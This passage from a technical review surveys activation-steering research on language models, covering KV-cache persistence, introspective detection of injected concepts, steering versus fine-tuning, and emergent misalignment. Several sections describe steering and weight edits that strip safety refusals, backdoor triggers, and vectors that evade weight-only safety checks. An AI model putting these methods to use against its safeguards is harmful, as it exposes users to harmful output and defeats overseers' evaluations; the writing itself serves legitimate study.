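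Steering vectors for word tasks behaved differently. The researchers gave a Llama model ten English words, each paired with the Spanish translation of another word in the list so that the examples hid the task. They then added a vector built from correctly paired examples. As a benchmark, they instead replaced the hidden states at the same layer and every later one with those from a correct prompt. The vector produced 82% of the benchmark's gain in the model's preference for the right answer, but it was 26 times as long as the difference between the two prompts' hidden states at that layer. Scaled down to the length of that difference, it produced less than 2% of the gain. In a Qwen model turning verbs into the past tense, the vector was 77 times as long as the corresponding difference and produced 54% of the gain. Three other directions, including one built for a different task, did slightly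 better at that length.

These results resemble Che and Li's finding that the unknown-name feature had little effect within its natural range. The models could still have a natural state for translation. Copying in the natural state at the one layer also did almost nothing, so the information may be spread over several tokens or layers. But the vector evidently doesn't work by restoring the natural state where it acts.

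Shih and colleagues also added vectors at their usual layer and subtracted them again at a later one. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vectors late in the network. They therefore found no sign that briefly adding a vector puts the network into a self-sustaining state.

Common reading tools can miss the change. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models on 12 simple tasks and used the logit lens to look for the correct answer in their middle layers. Steering sometimes worked even when the answer had not been readable at any layer beforehand. In those cases, it made the answer readable in Mistral models but barely changed the readings in Llama and Gemma models, where it worked equally well. Comparing the steered model's hidden states with those from an unsteered run on the same text is a safer check.

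### Whether a prompt could produce the same states

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost never produces a hidden state that exactly matches one a prompt could produce. A model with a limited vocabulary and context length accepts only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many hidden states at a given layer. Because the space of possible states is continuous, a random vector has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them.

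Steering vectors aren't random, because they come from the same weights as the states they alter. The proof handles this by writing the gap between a steered state and another prompt's natural state as a function of the weights $\Theta$:

$$g(\Theta) = \left\lVert r'(\Theta) - \left(r(\Theta) + v(\Theta)\right)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $r'$ is the other prompt's state, $r$ is the steered run's state just before the addition, and $v$ is the vector. In networks with the usual smooth activation functions, the gap $g$ is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of producing. Mishra and colleagues constructed weights for which $g$ is not zero, which rules out the first case. The result still holds after ordinary training. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

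The theorem concerns exact matches, and two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same state either, so the theorem alone can't show that steered states are strange. The experiments are more informative. In three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, the researchers used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying every token in turn. It worked on natural states but failed at the first token on steered ones, which were far from every candidate. The nearest candidates mostly reproduced the original prompt, and that prompt produced the ordinary, unsteered answer.

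The researchers also tried to imitate refusal steering by filling the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 or 64 examples, a Llama model complied more often, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones, so the prompt and the vector produced similar behaviour through different internal states. How close a better prompt could come is still unknown. The proof does not cover the rounding of numbers in practical systems, although the search also failed in a model with heavily rounded weights.

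The difference matters when someone uses steering to judge a model's safety. Mishra and colleagues forced answers to harmful requests to begin with the word "Here", and an ordinary Llama model then complied 93% of the time. A version with extra safety training never complied under this attack, but with steering it complied 91% of the time. That result is a concern for anyone who publishes the model's weights, since others can then steer it. If users can only type text, the result doesn't show that some prompt would succeed. The theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt either, since different hidden states can lead to the same words.

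### What stays in the cache

Switching off the steering code stops new additions but leaves the old ones in place. Above the steered layer, the KV cache holds keys, which help to set the attention scores, and values that the network computed from steered states. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a steered token $i$ has this cached value in the next layer:

$$W_V(h_i + \alpha s) = W_V h_i + \alpha W_V s$$

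Even after steering stops, a later token that gives steered token $i$ a share $a_i$ of its attention receives $a_i\,\alpha W_V s$, where $W_V$ is one of the network's fixed weight matrices. If steered tokens get 30% of an attention head's attention, 30% of this direct contribution remains. Subtracting the vector further up the network, as Shih and colleagues did, removes it from the running total, whereas switching off the steering code leaves its contribution in the cache.

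*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) presents a method that edits the cached keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt. Because the cache persists, the edit influences every later token.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model could report on steering that had already ended. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, and vectors for nine concepts, including bread, fear, truth and programming. The experiment had four steps:

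1. They added a concept's vector at layers 21 to 42 while the network processed a fixed first turn, made up of a user message about the experiment and a prewritten reply.
2. They removed the vector and kept the cache.
3. They added a second user message asking whether the model detected an injected thought, and began its answer with "The answer is".
4. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

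The model wrote nothing while the vector was on, so it had no odd text from which to guess.

With no further explanation, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explained how attention gives later tokens access to earlier states and included the abstract of a study in which other models had detected injections. The probability of "yes" was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

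Injecting a vector might simply make "yes" more likely whatever the question. On factual questions with clear answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, the shift was less than 0.2 percentage points. Random noise of the same size as the vectors hardly affected the answer about injected thoughts. But on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection raised "yes" by up to 26 points, and under several prompts by more than on the question about injected thoughts. Some of the effect may therefore be a general shift towards "yes" when the model is uncertain.

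To test whether the cache still held the specific concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick it from a shuffled, numbered list. They read the digit probabilities at layer 62 with the logit lens and measured success as mutual information, which is zero for guessing and 3.17 bits for perfect identification of nine concepts. It was 1.05 bits with the explanatory document and 1.66 bits with the best of 24 prompts. With the document, the readout was correct in 99.7% of cases for programming and 96% for truth. But the readout was "programming" in 43% of cases across all nine concepts, and it was almost never correct for cats or bread.

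Under injection, the logit lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, but that probability fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Someone who looked only at the model's answers would therefore underestimate what remained in the cache.

Results on two larger models were mixed. The table gives accuracy on the direct question about injected thoughts, averaged over trials with and without an injection, so chance is 50%.

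| Model | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen 72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 70B | 75% | 38% |

The document helped both Qwen models, but it led the Llama model to report an injection in 97% of trials without one. Wording also mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked the 32B model only whether some concept seemed salient, accuracy was between 68% and 84%. Falsely telling the model that they had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as correctly describing the injection, so the results don't show that it could distinguish the two interventions.

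Lederman and Mahowald, who ran similar experiments, argue that readings like the one at layer 62 show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Persistence matters more than recognition for judging whether steering is over.

An evaluator should clear the cache before concluding that the effects of steering are gone. After switching off the vector, the evaluator can ask the same question with the old cache, with a cache recomputed from the same transcript, and in a new conversation without the transcript. If the answers differ between the old and recomputed caches, stored states are still having an effect. If they differ between the recomputed cache and the new conversation, the cause is the text of the transcript. Clearing the cache is especially important on a server that reuses the cache of a common prompt,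 because one steered pass could then affect many conversations.

### What models report about injected concepts and imposed words

Models can sometimes report that a steering vector is being applied while it is active. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a thought might be injected and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

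*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this ability in Gemma 3 27B to features in the layers just after the injection, which respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that promote the default answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends largely on other parts of the network. The base model could not tell injected trials from ordinary ones. In another model, which had checkpoints from each stage of training, the ability first appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A vector can therefore trigger reactions unrelated to the behaviour its developer wanted, and tests should allow for the possibility that the model detects the steering.

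Lindsey also asked Claude what word a sentence brought to mind, but filled in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the imposed word. With the injection, the model more often answered that it had meant to say the word, and it made up a reason for doing so.

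Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The matching vector reduced disavowals more than a vector for a random word did. Injecting the matching vector only after the imposed word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on states the network stored before the word appeared.

This suggests a difference between words imposed by adjusting logits and words imposed by steering activations. Changing only the logits leaves the earlier hidden states as they were, so they may still favour "Paris" after the model has written "Lyon". Activation steering changes the hidden states first, and those states then produce the word. A model may therefore be more likely to disown a word that came from adjusted logits than the same word produced by a vector. Lindsey's experiment did not compare the two directly, and whether a model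 reverts to its original answer partway through a response is a separate question.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar dependence on the cache in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food, imposed an opening about haggis, and had it report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Then they replaced the cached entries for the question with entries from a question specifically about haggis. Across five topics, the probability of reporting an imposed opening was between 56% and 99% before the swap. Afterward it was below 1% for four topics and 16% for the other. The opposite swap could make the model disown answers it had chosen freely. Both swaps worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare the answer with the cached question when it reports on the answer.

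A model could produce these results without a general view of its own intentions. Lindsey suggests a narrower mechanism, in which attention checks how well an output fits the states before it. Such a check would help the model predict text and resist users who attribute to it words it didn't write. The haggis result may have an even simpler explanation, because the swapped entries carry a different question and the model may only be checking whether the answer fits that question. The bread vector may likewise act as if the sentence had been about bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable reply. In a related experiment, though, Claude could often report the injected word and still copy out a sentence correctly.

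Models can also sometimes detect imposed text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when prompted, flagged 9% to 35% of imposed passages that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model flagged the passage, while a mismatch with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Models often returned to their usual answer without reporting that the passage wasn't theirs. A steered model's statement that it meant what it wrote is therefore weak evidence about its aims. The statement may reflect only how well the words fit the model's style and the cached states before them.

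## Comparing a steered model with a fine-tuned one

Fine-tuning changes hidden states too. If a developer runs the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same text, their hidden states at a given layer and token differ by some vector:

$$\delta = h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

Adding $\delta$ to the original model's hidden state gives exactly the tuned model's state. This is useless as a steering method, because finding $\delta$ requires the tuned model and a new calculation for every token. But it lets us compare the two methods by asking how simple the added vector can be. If one fixed vector reproduces nearly all the effect of a fine-tune, then the training did little more than steer. The more the vector has to vary with the text, the more the training has changed the computation itself.

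### What a small change does to one layer

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works out the comparison for the MLP in a single layer. In its simplest form, an MLP multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W_1$, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$:

$$m = \phi(W_1 h), \qquad y = W_2\, m$$

Steering before the MLP replaces $h$ with $h + \Delta h$. Fine-tuning replaces the matrices with $W_1 + \Delta W_1$ and $W_2 + \Delta W_2$. For small changes we can ignore products of two small quantities, which leaves

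$$\Delta y_{\text{steer}} \approx W_2\left[\phi'(W_1 h) \odot (W_1\,\Delta h)\right]$$

$$\Delta y_{\text{tune}} \approx W_2\left[\phi'(W_1 h) \odot (\Delta W_1\, h)\right] + \Delta W_2\, m$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The bracketed parts have the same form, and they are equal when $W_1\,\Delta h = \Delta W_1\, h$. The last term, $\Delta W_2\, m$, has no counterpart in the steering equation. It changes what the MLP writes out in response to features it has already computed, and steering the input cannot generally copy that. Most current models use an MLP with a third matrix, which makes the algebra longer but leaves the same extra term.

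Steering after the MLP removes the obstacle, because a vector added to $y$ can take the place of $\Delta W_2\, m$. The researchers recommend steering even later, after the layer has added its attention and MLP outputs to the running total. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was 40% to 70% as large as that total, so steering the MLP's output alone leaves out much of what fine-tuning can change.

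The equations also explain when a constant vector is enough. The term $\Delta W_1\, h$ depends on the input, so a fixed $\Delta h$ can match it only if the weight change adds roughly the same thing every time. The smallest LoRA update, of rank 1, makes this easy to see. It has the form $\Delta W = b\,a^\top$, and therefore

$$\Delta W\, h = b\,(a^\top h)$$

The update always adds the direction $b$, scaled by $a^\top h$, which depends on the input. If $a^\top h$ hardly varies, the fine-tune is a steering vector stored in the weights. If it is large only for questions about basketball players, the fine-tune is a steering vector applied mainly to those questions.

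For their experiments, the researchers let the added vector depend on the hidden state, using two small matrices $U$ and $V$ at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + UVh$$

$V$ compresses the hidden state to eight numbers and $U$ expands them again. The researchers froze the original weights and trained only these matrices, which add about 0.04% to the model's parameters. They tested four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks of common sense, mathematics and long nested expressions. Average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. The method also worked with reinforcement learning, where trained steering raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 10% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 82% for LoRA.

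This method differs greatly from the usual steering vector, such as the one Cheng and colleagues built by averaging hidden states over 256 prompts, without training. It learns from the same examples as the fine-tuned model, with the same objective, and what it adds varies with the input. Someone could reasonably call it fine-tuning with the new weights stored separately. When the researchers instead trained a single constant vector per layer, average accuracy fell 1.7 to 4.7 points behind full fine-tuning, and a Qwen model lost almost 12 points on the nested expressions. Their comparison also covers only accuracy, so it can't establish that the two kinds of model have similar hidden states or make the same mistakes.

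### What each can do that the other cannot

The same paper proves that steering and fine-tuning are not interchangeable. Take a block that receives $x$, computes features $F(x)$ and adds them to $x$. Suppose that the features themselves are fixed, that fine-tuning can change only how the block writes them out, and that steering applies a linear change to the block's total output. The $i$-th number in the output then has one of two forms:

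$$\text{fine-tuning: } x_i + \sum_j \alpha_j F_j(x) \qquad\quad \text{steering: } \sum_j \beta_j\left(x_j + F_j(x)\right)$$

Fine-tuning can reweight the features but can't change the $x_i$ that the block passes through. Steering acts after the block has added $x_j$ and $F_j(x)$ together, so it can reweight everything, but not the two terms separately.

A block with a single number and $F(x) = \max(0, x)$ is enough to show the difference. In the table, $\alpha = 4$ for fine-tuning and $\beta = 2$ for steering.

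| Input | Original output | Fine-tuned: $x + 4F(x)$ | Steered: $2(x + F(x))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

No value of $\alpha$ changes the fine-tuned output for −1, because the feature is zero for that input. The steered output for 1 is −2 times the steered output for −1 for every $\beta$. Using both methods together can produce almost any pair of outputs for 1 and −1.

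The researchers therefore tried training LoRA and steering together. This helped little at first because both learned nearly the same directions. Forcing them to use perpendicular directions produced some gains, mostly small. A Qwen model solved 38.8% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 38.3% with a larger LoRA update alone.

The proof rules out exact equivalence only in a simplified block. Real fine-tuning also changes the weights that compute $F$, and a network has dozens of blocks, so a later block can make up for what an earlier one could not do. The proof therefore doesn't show how closely each method can approximate the other in a full network. It also doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning is the deeper of the two, since each can do something the other can't.

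### Fine-tunes that amount to one vector

A harder test for steering is a fine-tune that seems to teach the model something. In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws a conclusion that no single training example contains. For instance, developers train it on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and it can then name the city and answer questions about it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied four such tasks in Gemma 3 12B:

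- **Risk:** the model learns to pick the risky option, or the safe one, and researchers then ask it to describe its own attitude to risk.
- **Cities:** the model learns distances from a city with a codename and has to identify it.
- **Functions:** the model learns inputs and outputs of a Python function with a codename and has to describe the function.
- **Backdoor:** the model learns to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and has to report that it has such a trigger.

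The researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA on its MLPs and found that changing one well-chosen layer worked at least as well as changing every layer. They then recorded the vector that this one-layer update added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They compared the 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Almost every pair had an absolute value close to 1, so the update used essentially one direction across both texts, although it had room for 64.

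When the researchers extracted that direction and added it to the original model, the model reproduced the behaviour, though less reliably than the fine-tuned one. Vectors they trained from scratch did better, matching or beating LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks. The logit lens gave words such as "cautious" and "lowering" for the vector from the model trained to avoid risk, but no readable words for the cities.

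Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the concept, such as caution or Tokyo, and that many of its later computations use that representation. Training then only has to find a direction that activates the representation to produce the surprising abilities. On this account, the fine-tuned model has learned which city the codename stands for and uses what it already knew about that city.

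In the city and function tasks, however, the vectors relied on steering code that located the codename and added them only there. The comparison with LoRA is also less demanding than it sounds, because LoRA on every layer almost completely failed the city and function tests, possibly from overfitting.

The main failure was the backdoor task, where neither LoRA nor a vector produced a model that could report its trigger, so the task doesn't distinguish the two methods. Both did, however, make the model take risks only when the trigger was present, with almost perfect accuracy on new examples. So a vector can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt even though the code adds it every time. It probably does this by making the last token attend to the trigger if there is one. When the researchers restored that token's original queries, which determine what it attends to, the conditional behaviour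 disappeared.

Subtracting the hidden state for the codename from the average hidden state for "London" gives an obvious candidate vector, which also worked in early layers. The trained vectors pointed in directions almost unrelated to it, and repeated training runs produced vectors that had little in common with one another.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to other kinds of self-description. The researchers fine-tuned models to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to play a game of getting the user to say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as whether they write secure or insecure code. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

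| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 32, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| LoRA of rank 1, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A single vector recovered nearly all the effect of the rank-1 update, though the larger update kept a small lead in the word game, the most complicated task. The vectors didn't give the models a general ability to describe themselves. When the researchers applied a vector for risky choices in the insecure-code setting, at most 22% of answers were correct, and when they swapped the vector and setting, at most 11% were. The scores measure only what the models reported, so they don't show whether a steered model would write insecure code as often as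 the fine-tuned one.

### Reasoning trained with rewards

A constant vector seems less likely to be enough for learning to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four models, rewarding correct final answers. It compared training all the weights, a rank-4 LoRA update, and only one constant vector per layer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on problems of the same kind.

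| Model | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The vectors recovered most of the gain in every model but fell 5 to 7 points short in three of them, and LoRA closed most of that gap. Results varied more on the harder MATH problems, where the vectors beat full training by 7 points in the smallest general model and trailed it by about 5 in two others. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the vectors always adding the same thing, which fits the algebra above.

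Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills that the original model already has. They acknowledge that their argument assumes a vector can only strengthen existing features. This is plausible, since a few constant vectors have little room to store new methods of calculation. But the vectors probably unlocked less reasoning than the table suggests. The reward counted only answers the model wrote inside a special box, and a model that scores 0.6% on school maths is probably failing to follow the format as well as failing to solve problems.

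In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied what such vectors do in the Llama Instruct model from the first study and in a larger Qwen maths model. They measured performance by the average score on six maths benchmarks.

| Setting | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Original, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
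| Best vector at a single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Vectors at all layers together came within a point of full training, and no single layer did as well. In the second row, removing the randomness from the original model's choices gave over a third of the gain from full training in Qwen and two-thirds in Llama, without any training.

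The vector at Qwen's last layer raised the score to 29.4, about half the gain from full training. No layer follows it, so it adjusts the logits directly, just like the decoding-time steering discussed earlier. It mainly made the answer more likely to begin with the word "To". Simply putting "To" at the start of the original model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, roughly three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. A good part of what looks like trained reasoning in Qwen therefore comes from starting the answer with the right word.

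Vectors at earlier layers were more effective and worked differently. Sinii and colleagues traced their effects through the network and found that they did not turn into the vectors trained at later layers. The next-to-last vector in Qwen acted mainly through the MLP and made words such as "calculations" more likely where the original model would have moved on to its solution.

The researchers also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain from its own vectors. The figure was 74% for Llama and 55% for the 7B Qwen. Because these vectors still worked after instruction tuning, the tuning must have left many of the relevant directions in place. However, vectors from the 7B maths model made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse.

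### Harmful answers after narrow training

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a vector could produce this effect in a model without that training. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original on 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states at each layer. They then added three times this average to the original model's hidden states at a few middle layers while it read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens.

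This vector comes from a trained model, but the researchers did not train the vector directly. The table gives the share of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT that received a harmful and coherent answer.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
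| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

The vector produced more harmful answers than the fine-tune in all six models on both benchmarks. A vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the insecure examples were responsible. A safety check that tests only a steered system's weights would not detect the vector's effect.

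But steering with the vector did not reproduce the fine-tuned model's behavior. On this benchmark, fine-tuning made Gemma and Llama slightly less likely to give harmful answers, while steering them with vectors taken from the fine-tuned versions made harmful answers much more likely. The fine-tuned models also tended to include unrequested code in their harmful answers, which the steered models did far less. The vector apparently exaggerates one part of what fine-tuning changed and omits others.

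Steering also had to exceed the change made by fine-tuning to produce many harmful answers. At a strength of 1, which matches that change, the steered 27B Qwen model gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for the fine-tuned model. The rate peaked at 37% at a strength of 2.5. At a strength of 5 it was zero, but only because all but four of the 313 answers were incoherent. Xu and colleagues attribute this kind of collapse to hidden states leaving the region from which the model can produce valid text. Because Cao and colleagues steered at four neighbouring layers, the additions accumulate, so the total change is probably several times larger than the stated strength. The results also depend on the settings. At a strength of 3, the sweep gave 13% where the main comparison gave 23%, and steering at only the last two of the four layers did almost nothing.

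The test also limits the conclusion, because StrongREJECT consists of direct requests for harmful help and so mostly measures whether a model still refuses. Researchers first noticed emergent misalignment in answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. A model can give alarming answers to those questions while still refusing direct requests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the vector weakens refusal in many areas, but weaker evidence that it transfers a general tendency to misbehave.

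### Reading what a fine-tune changed

Subtracting hidden states can also help someone who has a fine-tuned model and wants to know what the training did. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text, ideally text that has nothing to do with the suspected training.
2. Subtract the hidden states at a chosen layer and average the differences over many texts.
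3. Interpret the average, for example by turning it into words with the logit lens.
4. Intervene, by adding the difference to see whether the trained behaviour appears or grows, and by removing it to see whether the behaviour fades.

The last step is necessary for the same reason that a probe isn't enough on its own.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 33 narrowly trained models. Some were trained on false facts or bad advice, some were trained to play a game of hiding a word, and one had come to love cats after training on lists of numbers. The researchers used the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and took activations from the middle layer. They read the average activation differences with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt asking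 the model to repeat a word and records the word it produces. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top word was "Culinary".

Adding the activation difference to the fine-tuned model made it write text much like its training data, even when the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to identify what each model had been trained for. GPT-5 identified the general purpose in 91% of cases when it could question the models five times. Without the activation differences, it succeeded in only 39% of cases, even when it could question them 50 times.

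To test whether the difference mattered to the model, they replaced the part of each tuned hidden state that lies along $\bar\delta$, the average difference, with the original model's value:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

$P$ picks out the component along $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. The tuned models became worse at predicting their training data, so they had been using the difference. Two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary web text. Minder and colleagues therefore regard the trace as a kind of overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking-related text, even when the input is about something else.

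An average difference combines everything that training changed. A **crosscoder** is meant to separate those changes. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. A feature that matters only in the fine-tuned model should have a much longer direction there. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such features after narrow training, because the two models are still so similar that learning their shared features accounts for almost all of the reduction in training loss.

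In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserved most of the crosscoder's features for differences between the two models and trained them to predict $h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$ directly. They also had each model write answers, then ran both models on all the answers to show where they diverge. The method found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all 10 narrowly trained models tested, while earlier crosscoders did so in at most 6. When they compared two identical copies of a model, no feature stood out, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

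Kassem and colleagues also steered the original models along the features they had found. In most cases, the original model then behaved like the fine-tuned one. For example, it offered speculative financial advice or accepted a false claim about baking that it normally rejected. The original network evidently already used these features, and fine-tuning made it use them more. The cat-loving model was a partial exception, because steering its original version produced affection for animals in general. The models trained on bad advice had a second important feature, which controlled refusal, so even narrow training can change more than one thing.

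It is doubtful that these findings carry over to ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of chat tuning, which covers many subjects, and a partial trace of training for a broad specialist domain. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data weakened the trace sharply, even at one part unrelated text to ten parts narrow data. At equal parts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the training's purpose. The mixing sometimes weakened the false beliefs too, particularly in a Llama model, but in other cases the trace faded while much of the training's effect remained. A small average difference is therefore not evidence that a fine-tune changed little.

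The same doubt applies to the vectors that replaced fine-tunes. The city, risk, insecure-code and secret-word experiments all used training data with a single theme, which is the kind of thing one constant direction can capture. The maths experiments required more varied behaviour, and one vector per layer came close to matching full training but often fell short. No comparable experiment has replaced a whole programme of chat or safety training with a constant vector.

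### Steering written into the weights

A developer can also make a steering direction permanent, as Ferrando and colleagues did in Gemma. Let $d$ be a direction of length 1, such as the one for refusal, and let $W$ be any matrix whose output the network adds to its hidden states. The edit

$$W' = W - d\,d^\top W$$

removes everything that $W$ writes along $d$, so it has the same effect as deleting that component from the hidden states while the model runs. Replacing the minus sign with a plus and a chosen strength amplifies the direction instead. A constant vector doesn't fit into $W$ in this way, because it has to appear whatever the input, and a matrix only transforms its input.

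In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) made such edits to five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned all the weights. One edit suppressed refusal and the other amplified brevity. For supervised training, they used a general collection of instructions and answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. For RLHF, in which a model learns from a reward based on human preferences, they used a different set of prompts and a reward model that gave low scores to harmful answers. The table gives averages over the five models.

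| Measure | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised training | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

The researchers calculated how much of each edit's effect survived in each model and averaged the results. The edit that suppressed refusal lost 69% of its effect under supervised training and 2% under RLHF. The brevity edit lost 27% under supervised training and nothing under RLHF. We can't rank the two training methods from these figures, because the data and the amount of training also differed. The results are consistent with a steered behaviour fading when the new data encourages the opposite behaviour. The supervised data contained written refusals for the model to imitate, while few examples in either set encouraged long answers.

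Llama 3 8B kept 56% of the suppression after supervised training, while SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, kept none. SOLAR's recovery may be partly new learning, since the same training raised the refusal rate of its unedited version from 60% to 79%. The other four models refused almost everything to begin with, so their rates could not rise much.

The obvious explanation is that training had put the missing direction back into the weights. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the matrices wrote along $d$ at each stage:

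$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{final}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the matrices write along $d$ as strongly as they did originally. The average over all 20 runs was 0.004. Even in the supervised runs where most of the refusals came back, it was 0.01.

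Refusal can return without the edit being undone because a network has many ways to produce the same behaviour. Suppose that later layers decide whether to refuse from a score $r = w^\top h$, and that $w$ originally equals $d$. The edit makes $d^\top h$ zero, so the score is zero and the model complies. But harmful requests still differ from harmless ones along other directions, since the model can still tell what they are about. Let $e$ be one of those directions. If training changes $w$ to $d + c\,e$, the score becomes

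$$r = d^\top h + c\,e^\top h = c\,e^\top h$$

which is high for harmful requests again, although nothing writes along $d$. Training changes whichever weights improve its predictions fastest. It has no record of the original weights and gains nothing by returning to them.

This is only an illustration, and Glass and colleagues did not trace the route their models took. They found that training changed the weights along $d$ about three times as much as along random directions. But the new pattern was almost unrelated to the old one (cosine similarity 0.07), so the matrices were writing along $d$ in response to different inputs. They suspect that the models reused other parts of their existing machinery for refusal. If so, removing the same direction again might no longer stop the refusals, but the researchers did not test this.

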